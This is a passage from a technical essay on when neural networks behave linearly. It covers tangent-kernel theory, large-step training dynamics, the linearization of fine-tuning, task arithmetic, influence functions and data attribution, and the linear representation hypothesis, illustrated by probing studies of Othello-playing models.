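Another test used programs that repeatedly choose among several actions and learn from the rewards. Such a program has to balance repeating actions that have earned rewards against trying actions it knows little about. Kernel theory gives a formula for how much weight to put on uncertainty. In the experiments, this weight grew so large that the program did almost nothing but explore, and it often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no discernible difference. A small constant weight worked best, and the algorithm's designers had also used a constant in their own experiments. The formula comes from a worst-case guarantee, so it may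 have failed as much because that guarantee is loose as because the network is nonlinear.

The last area was forgetting, in which a network loses accuracy on old tasks as it learns new ones. Earlier work had found that wider networks forget less, possibly because they are lazier. In two-layer networks, Wenger and colleagues found that forgetting fell with width and that the weights moved relatively less. Wider residual networks also forgot less, but only when training on each task stopped early, and mainly because they had learned less. When residual networks trained fully on every task, extra width did not reduce forgetting, and the wider networks' weights still moved a long way.

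Wenger and colleagues used the scaling under which networks become lazy at infinite width. That limit did not describe their networks because the networks were too narrow, not because the scaling favoured feature learning.

Theorists in 2026 mostly treat the fixed kernel as a solved special case. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* derives it in three lines, then says that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that learning rate, width and initial weight scale jointly determine the regime. Some theories use both regimes in turn. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), for example, analyses modular addition with a fixed-representation approximation for the early stage and a feature-learning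 one for the late stage.

According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), kernel theory gives a full account of training, generalization and uncertainty, but no comparable theory exists for feature learning. Practitioners therefore still use some methods whose justification comes from the kernel regime, such as penalizing the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. This penalty has a precise statistical meaning when the kernel is fixed, but that justification does not carry over to a network whose kernel changes.

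Most of this evidence concerns networks trained from random weights, but Simon cites recent evidence that fine-tuning pretrained language models can be close to linear.

### Steps too large for a fixed kernel

The equation for the outputs assumes infinitely small steps, but engineers use large ones to save time. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and the linearized loss has a curvature of 50 in its steepest direction, so the gradient along that direction is 50 times the distance to the minimum. Each step then covers 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 times that distance and lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side. After ten steps, the distance is about 58 times what it was at the start. A linear model with this curvature is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/50 = 0.04. The theorem of Lee and colleagues limits the learning rate to a value at or just below this, so it does not cover a rate of 0.05.

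A nonlinear model may still converge, because its curvature can change. For example, if f = ab starts at a = 7 and b = 1 with a target of 6, the output is 7, the error is 1 and the kernel is 49 + 1 = 50, which is also the curvature of the linearized loss. The table shows gradient descent on this model with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Step | Error with the kernel fixed at 50 | True error | True kernel |
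|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.48 | 48.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 50.4 |
| 7 | −17.1 | −8.3 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 29.0 |
| 12 | 129.7 | 0.2 | 27.9 |

For the first few steps, the true error grows almost as fast as the linear model predicts. The large errors then cause large changes in the weights, and the kernel falls below 40, the highest value at which a learning rate of 0.05 is stable. The error then shrinks, and the model converges to a solution where the curvature is roughly half its original value.

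If e is the error, y the target and η the learning rate, one step changes the kernel K by exactly

ηe²(ηK − 4) − 4ηey.

The last term changes sign whenever the error does, so its contributions partly cancel when the error oscillates. The first term is negative as long as ηK is below 4, and its size grows with the square of the error. A learning rate between 2/K and 4/K therefore makes the fixed-kernel model diverge but can move the real model to a flatter region. In this example ηK starts at 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would start at 5 and the real model would diverge too.

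Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behaviour in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism. They found it in deep networks as well as in a solvable model close to this one. Fort and colleagues cite their work as showing that even infinitely wide networks can leave the kernel regime if the learning rate is above a threshold set by the curvature, and that these networks then outperform the kernel.

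In a catapult, the curvature starts above the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks often reach this limit from below. In full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the largest curvature of the loss tended to rise until it reached about 2/η, which is 40 for a learning rate of 0.05. It then hovered around that value while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. A linearized network trained on the square loss has constant curvature, so it cannot reproduce this behavior.

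The curvature stops rising because of a term that a linearization in the weights leaves out. Suppose the weights jump back and forth across a valley, landing a distance x from the bottom each time. The gradient across the valley reverses with each jump, so it cancels on average. But the steepness of the valley varies along its length, which adds to the gradient a term equal to x²/2 times the derivative of the curvature along the valley. This term is the same on both sides, so it doesn't cancel, and it pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. The push strengthens as the oscillations widen, until the curvature is back at the threshold and the oscillations stop growing.

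Cohen and other colleagues turned this into a quantitative theory in 2024. Their central flow is a differential equation for the path of the weights averaged over the oscillations. It includes the push towards lower curvature, with its strength calculated to keep the curvature at the threshold. Training at large step sizes can therefore be predictable even where a fixed kernel fails completely. However, the theory covers only full-batch training, and solving the equation requires computing the network's actual curvature along the way.

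### Linearizing again at every step

If one linearization at the start is not accurate enough, a researcher can use many. Alan Jeffares, Alicia Curth and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed this in 2024 as a telescoping model of a trained network. It linearizes the network at its current weights before every training step and adds up the predicted changes in the output:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·Δw₁ + ∇f₁(x)·Δw₂ + … + ∇f_{T−1}(x)·Δw_T.

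Δw₁ is the change in the weights in the first step, and ∇f₁(x) is the vector of derivatives after that step. In the earlier two-weight example, with ten short steps and the derivatives recomputed each time, the telescoping sum is 3, close to the true rise of 3.11.

Recomputing the derivatives at each step accounts for the moving linearization point, but each step still has to be short for the telescoping sum to be accurate. In the catapult example, the sum gives an output of 3.1 after 12 steps, while the true output is 6.2. The linear approximation omits a remainder of η²e²f at each step, which is positive whenever the output f is positive, so the errors mostly add up.

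The more fundamental limitation is that the formula needs the derivatives at every stage of training, which are available only after running the training. The tangent kernel originally appealed to theorists because they could compute it at the start and know the result in advance. The telescoping model doesn't allow this, but it can help explain a finished run, because each term in the sum splits into contributions from individual training examples, weighted by the kernel at that moment. Jeffares and colleagues used it this way to study grokking and double descent, and to compare neural networks with gradient-boosted trees, which also build their predictions by adding up many small corrections.

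To predict training in advance when the kernel changes, we need a rule for how it changes. In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps a² − b² at its starting value c, so the kernel is always √(c² + 4f²). Since c is fixed, the kernel depends only on the current output f, and the equation for the output can be solved without tracking the weights. In a deep network, the kernel's rate of change depends on higher derivatives of the output, whose own rates of change depend on still higher ones, and there is no known general way to end this sequence.

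One can also train a network normally for a while, then linearize it once and continue training the linear model. In experiments by Fort and colleagues, this matched the performance of full training when they linearized the network after 15% to 45% of the training time. The nonlinear training before that point still has to be run.

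## Whether a trained model responds linearly to further training

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a linearization at that point might describe the rest of training, as it did for the networks that Fort and colleagues linearized partway through training.

The lazy-training criterion suggests that linearizing a trained model should work when its output has little further to move. Suppose f = ab has trained from a = b = 1 to a = b = 2, where its output is 4, and a new task requires 4.4. The linearization gives a step of 0.1 in each weight, which brings the output to 4.41. The rise is 2.5% larger than intended, compared with 75% when the output had to rise by 3 from a = b = 1. But if the new task requires an output of −4, the linearized step brings both weights to 0, so the output is 0 instead of −4. Pretraining therefore helps a linear approximation mainly on tasks close to what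 the model can already do.

### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed that fine-tuning a wide enough model stays in the lazy regime, assuming that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the new task without further training when given a suitable prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also shows that the tangent kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable if the model is wide enough.

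The prompt matters because it can turn the new task into one the model was already trained to do. Standard fine-tuning adds a new classifier on top of the model. To classify a film review, prompt-based fine-tuning instead adds words such as "This is" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. A model trained to fill in missing words can often do this passably before any fine-tuning.

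Malladi and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a model of this kind with 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They compared regression using the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights with prompt-based fine-tuning. The table shows some of the results for 64 examples per label.

| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Kernel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
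| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Polarity of short opinions (MPQA) | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| The same, on image captions (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

One study found that the kernel could match fine-tuning on 12 of 14 tasks, and that on 8 of these fine-tuning itself also behaved linearly. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points without one.

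Malladi and colleagues blamed poor prompts for the failures. The TREC prompt was just a colon. For MNLI and SNLI, inserting "Maybe" between the two sentences produced ungrammatical text, and the MPQA prompt suited full sentences better than the one- or two-word phrases in that dataset. This explanation works less well for other comparisons between tasks. The kernel could solve two sentence-pair tasks on which the pretrained model was near chance, but it could not solve MNLI or SNLI, on which the model was well above chance. If only closeness to a solution mattered, one would expect the kernel to do better on MNLI and SNLI than on the other two tasks.

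The tests for linear behaviour were also lenient. A task passed the first test if the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, for example, a linearized model at 75% would pass. The second test required the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2, so a task could pass even if every entry nearly tripled. Malladi and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand for ease of presentation, and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

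The choice of optimizer can also make fine-tuning behave nonlinearly. The kernel solved AG News, but fine-tuning on it with Adam did not behave linearly, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large. Adam also needs its own kernel, because its steps early in training depend mostly on the signs of the gradients. Malladi and colleagues used the inner product of one input's gradient with the signs of the other's. They note that, according to concurrent work, no kernel can describe the later stages of Adam training with large batches.

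*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports stronger evidence of stability. During fine-tuning of a large language model, the kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. However, cosine similarity can stay this high even when the model's learning speed on some patterns changes substantially. Suppose a kernel's two eigenvalues are 42 and 1, roughly the ratio Jacot and colleagues measured on handwritten digits. If the second eigenvalue tripled, the model would learn the second pattern three times as fast, but the cosine would still be 0.999.

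### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

Instead of hoping that fine-tuning stays near the pretrained weights, one can force it to. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss:

loss + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the pretrained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the weights back towards w₀, and the method applies it only when this pull would not increase the training loss.

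Their theory covers gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss. Let E be the size of the pretrained model's error on the new data, L the fastest rate at which the outputs can change as the weights move, and L′ the fastest rate at which the Jacobian can change. For a penalty that is always on, they prove that after training time t

‖w − w₀‖ ≤ 2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without a penalty, this bound becomes 2LEt and grows forever. With λ = 5, it never exceeds 0.4LE. If λ is at least 2LE/r, the weights stay within a distance r of where they started, so L and L′ only have to hold within that distance.

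The main theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the network and those of its linearization:

gap ≤ 2L²E(4L′E/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

This bound keeps growing with time however strong the penalty is. Suppose L, L′ and E all equal 1. Under the theorem's conditions, neither model's error ever exceeds its starting value of 1, so their outputs can't be more than 2 apart. At time 1, the bound is already looser than that, at 4 as λ approaches zero, 2.9 for λ = 5 and 2.1 for λ = 50. In this example, the theorem therefore adds no information from time 1 onwards, when the linear model may still have learned little beyond the patterns it learns fastest. A stronger penalty doesn't fix this, because the penalty in the proof applies only to the network. The linear model can still move away from the pretrained weights to fit the data.

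The experiments are more informative than the bound. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. They used the AdamW optimizer and cross-entropy loss, neither of which the theory covers. One task was SST-2 and the other was CoLA, in which the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

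| λ | CoLA: weight change | CoLA: gap to linearization | CoLA: accuracy (%) | SST-2: weight change | SST-2: gap to linearization | SST-2: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
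| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The penalty always reduced the weight change, but it did not always bring the network closer to its linearization. On SST-2, the gap between the two was larger at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 than with no penalty, and became smaller only at λ = 5. At λ = 50, the gap was down by 28% on CoLA and 39% on SST-2, but accuracy fell by 5.1 and 2.3 points, respectively.

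Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities. Without a penalty, it was 0.21 on CoLA and 0.54 on SST-2. A divergence of about 0.5 arises when one model gives one of two answers a probability of 95% and the other gives it 50%, so by this measure ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2 was far from linear.

They also tried to predict how well fine-tuning would work from the kernel at the start. If fine-tuning is linear, the training error lies between two limits set by the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest is almost always close to zero, which makes these limits very wide. For one kernel they measured, the error could be anywhere between 0.1% and 96% of that of a model that always predicts zero.

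The kernel's condition number, roughly its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, worked better for ranking tasks. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it from only 32 examples before fine-tuning RoBERTa-base on four tasks. With LoRA on the key matrices of three layers, accuracy rose as the condition number fell: 73% at 2,320 for CoLA, 84% at 451 for SST-2, 88% at 39 for Yelp reviews and 89% at 10 for IMDb reviews. On Yelp, computing the kernel took about four minutes and fine-tuning almost 13 hours. But the condition number was little help in choosing which layers to train for a given task. Across four choices of layers and matrices on Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The researchers argue that only choices with the same kind and number of trained weights are comparable.

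The title overstates these results. They show that a strong enough penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to its linearization, with some loss of accuracy, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. The appendix says that the analysis applies only to the penalized version, though the paper's authors believe that ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes include a similar pull implicitly.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

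Task arithmetic looks like evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the task vectors for several tasks to the pretrained weights can produce one model that does all of them, and subtracting a task vector can make the model forget that task. If the output were linear in the weights, adding two weight changes would add the two changes in output, so earlier researchers suspected that fine-tuning took place in the linear regime.

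Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether fine-tuning is linear, using three sizes of CLIP and eight image-classification tasks. They fine-tuned each model normally, then put the resulting weights into its linearization at the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning had been linear, the two versions would have performed alike, but the linearized version was much less accurate on single tasks. They also fine-tuned the linearization itself, which differs from the first procedure because it optimizes the weights for the linear model.

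The table gives results for the smallest and largest models. The last two columns show results after subtracting one task vector at a time while keeping at least 95% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet. Lower numbers there mean more forgetting.

| Model | All eight tasks added, smallest (%) | All eight tasks added, largest (%) | Task to forget, smallest (%) | Task to forget, largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
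| Pretrained | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuned normally | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuned normally, then linearized | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Linearized, then fine-tuned | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Linearizing the normally fine-tuned models lowered their accuracy on task addition by 10 to 14 points, so task arithmetic on ordinary models relies partly on their nonlinear behaviour. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that task arithmetic instead requires weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector changes the output only on that task's inputs.

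Linearity in the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for task arithmetic to work. Let f = abx₁ + cdx₂, with all four weights starting at 1. Inputs for the first task have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and inputs for the second have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Suppose fine-tuning on the first task raises a and b to 2.5, and fine-tuning on the second raises c and d to 2.5. Adding both task vectors to the starting weights gives 6.25 on each task, exactly as separate fine-tuning does, although the linearization predicts 4. The model f = w(x₁ + x₂) is linear in its weight, but both tasks use that weight. If each task needs w to rise by 1, adding both task vectors raises it by 2, which makes the output wrong on both tasks.

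Linearized CLIP models were nevertheless more disentangled than ordinary ones, which explains the last row of the table. They outperformed ordinary models at adding tasks by 5.1 points for the smallest model and 3.4 for the largest, so linearization may matter less at larger scales. Ordinary models were well disentangled only near the pretrained weights, and their tasks interfered when task vectors were scaled above their original length. Both kinds of model needed pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, ordinary fine-tuning of the smallest model reached 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model.

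### Removing a training example

Influence functions use a linear approximation to ask what a model would have learned without a particular training example. The approximation treats the trained weights as a function of how much that example counts in the average loss. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, then removing example z from N examples changes the weights and the loss on a test example by roughly

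change in weights ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N,

change in test loss ≈ ∇ℓ(test)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Removing one leaves a small imbalance, and the formula takes the step that would restore the balance if the curvature stayed the same.

A model that predicts the same number w for every example learns the mean of its targets if its loss is half the squared error. Trained on the targets 1, 2, 3 and 10, it learns w = 4. The loss on the last example has a gradient of 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example changes w by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of the other targets is 2. The formula underestimates the change because it ignores the reduction in total curvature when an example is removed. With 1,000 examples, the error from removing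 one would be only 0.1%, but if half of any dataset were removed at once, the true change would be twice the estimate.

Influence estimates can also be inaccurate for neural networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the effects of removing examples and training further. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for LeNet and 0.22 for ResNet-50. For an image with a median loss, the correlations were 0.82, 0.29 and 0.19.

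The accuracy also depended on details of training, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In a tiny network classifying iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was lower with weight decay (0.42) than without it (0.69).

On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues found that retraining was a poor standard of comparison there. Two more passes over the full training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. Such changes can easily be larger than the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million images.

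*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. The first is that retraining usually starts from the original random weights, whereas the formula describes a change from the trained weights. The second is the damping term that researchers add to make H invertible, which acts as a penalty on moving the weights. The third is that networks rarely reach an exact minimum, so retraining includes the effect of training for longer. The other two are the error of the linearization and the error of solving for H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) approximately. In most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

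Influence functions therefore approximate what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining. The PBRF is the result of starting from the trained weights and optimizing for three things at once: a higher loss on the removed example, outputs on the training data close to the original outputs, and weights close to the original weights. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with three measures of how removing an example affects test loss, using handwritten digits as the data.

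| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The penalty on moving the weights has the same form as the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add to fine-tuning, and it also helps by keeping the change small enough for a linear approximation. Bae and colleagues found that increasing the damping reduced the linearization error but increased the mismatch with undamped retraining. The linearization error also rose sharply as they removed more examples.

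Whether the PBRF is a useful substitute depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that it can identify mislabelled or influential examples. It is less suited to finding out whether a model trained without a particular example would still have learned something, because the PBRF starts from a model that has already learned it.

### Attribution in large language models

Inverting the Hessian is impossible for a model with billions of weights, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) targets the PBRF and uses a damped version of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were linear in its weights. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also compares linearized estimates for groups of examples with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining.

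First-order estimates can still agree with retraining when the retraining follows the original run closely. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.845 on GPT-2 between the estimated effects of 50 training sequences and the effects of leaving each one out of the same training trajectory. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

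In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures by teaching Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one task, the documents described made-up functions that always return the same value. TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. Over the same change, EK-FAC, which approximates the influence formula in another way, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's recovery rate almost to zero. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout, helped by the functions' unique names.

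The loss caused part of the problem. When a model gives the correct word a probability p, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is 1 − p times the size of the gradient of the log-odds. A word the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only 1% as much as it would with the log-odds as the objective, even if it is the word that states the fact. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes the contribution of the few relevant words with that of many irrelevant ones.

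Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring words or word pieces. They tested these changes on a simple method that multiplies gradients without using H, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added. Together, the changes raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%, while either change alone raised it to between 30% and 35%. Using the log-odds also improved results by a factor of up to 4.9 on an existing benchmark that checks attributions by retraining.

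Finding the documents that state a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing one of them. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one may change almost nothing, so a low influence score could be correct. High scores can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that evaluations on pretraining data have not checked whether high-scoring examples have the property under study or only a feature that often occurs with it.

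## Whether features are directions

The linear representation hypothesis is about a network's activations, with its weights held fixed, whereas task arithmetic and influence functions linearize the network in its weights. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Nelson Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. In their survey of the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

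### Strong, weak and causal forms

In 2024, Lewis Smith separated the strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from the weak form (some are). One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, but Lee and colleagues point out that nothing can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that it didn't cover the feature that failed.

Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a causal form of the hypothesis that features are directions in 2024, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It has three parts: the differences within all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to the activations changes it. They showed that the three agree under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Their proof covers only the last layer, and the definition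 applies only to concepts that have an opposite. For example, researchers have found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is unclear what the opposite of a text about the bridge would be.

According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), the linear representation hypothesis has historically meant both that each feature lies along a line and that an activation vector is the sum of the few features active at the time. A feature might need two dimensions and still add to the others, so evidence against one-dimensional features is not necessarily evidence against linearity.

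### Storing more features than dimensions

An activation vector in a large model has a few thousand dimensions, so it has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions. Text has far more properties worth recording. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which works because few features are active at once.

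Suppose a two-dimensional activation stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each measurement by two-thirds reduces the largest error to 1/3, and no linear readout can do better. But if only one feature is ever active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can identify the feature from the activation's direction and recover its strength exactly.

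Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two properties that come apart in this example. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with h equals zᵢ to within an error ε. Expanding bᵢ·h shows that every other active feature j adds interference of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) to the reading.

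If at most k of m features are active and each has a strength of at most 1, keeping every overlap below ε/k guarantees a total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough to read the features linearly, and that no arrangement of directions works with far fewer. Classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

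The formula in their proof shows that about 22,000 dimensions are enough to store a million features when ten are active at once and the error must stay below 0.5, just low enough to tell whether a feature is on or off. For a billion features, the figure rises to about 33,000. For a million features with 20 active at once, it rises to about 88,000. The figure therefore grows slowly with the total number of features but quickly with the number active together, at least when features are read linearly. The bound also covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. On most inputs the interference would partly cancel, so fewer dimensions might be enough if occasional misreadings are acceptable.

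Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout, as in a neuron, doesn't change the lower bound much. A network could therefore store features as a sum of vectors even if linear probes can't read many of them. When a linear probe fails, the features may be stored nonlinearly, or they may be stored linearly but packed too closely to read linearly. The researcher may also have probed for the wrong feature, as happened in work on the board game Othello.

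### The Othello case

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with black and white discs. A player flips a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, so one move can change the colour of distant discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares such as A4, with no information about the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on a set of games that included all four openings.

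Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. The same probes had an error of about 25% on the random network, so they couldn't simply have computed the board from any record of the moves.

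The nonlinear probes also passed a causal test. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The model evidently used the representation the probe had found, and Li and colleagues concluded that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

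The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted this. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 white. Black and white alternate turns, so in both cases the same square held the opponent's disc and the other held the disc of the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for this than "black" and "white".

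Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg retrained the probes on the same model using these labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer (%) | Best accuracy at any layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

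The linear figure for black and white is a little lower than the 79.6% that Li and colleagues reached, but both figures lead to the same conclusion.

The black-and-white probes fail on a parity problem. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product mt is then 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. If the activations contain m and t as separate directions, no linear probe can recover their product, because the product of two random bits is uncorrelated with either bit. A linear probe that identified all the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average, and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, which is what Nanda and colleagues measured.

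Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had read m and t and multiplied them. The control on the random network couldn't detect this, because a random network doesn't contain m. A linear probe trained only on moves where black was to play was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on white's moves once Nanda reversed its answers.

Causal tests supported the new labels too. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer, instead of using gradient descent as the earlier experiment had. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 of the nonlinear method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. However, the model also has ways to find legal moves that don't depend on the board. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the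 complete board did, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

The result has held up in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study of the same game, reports 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy for linear "mine" and "yours" probes and finds that they work even on a one-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy.

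The Othello case shows that a linear code can look nonlinear when researchers probe for the wrong feature. This is reassuring for defenders of the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since they can respond to any failed probe by proposing a different feature. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder", and give an example from physics. Suppose a neuron's value is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance.

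The new labels were justified in this case because they explained why the old ones failed and allowed a simpler intervention that worked at least as well. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had also predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

### Circles for days and months

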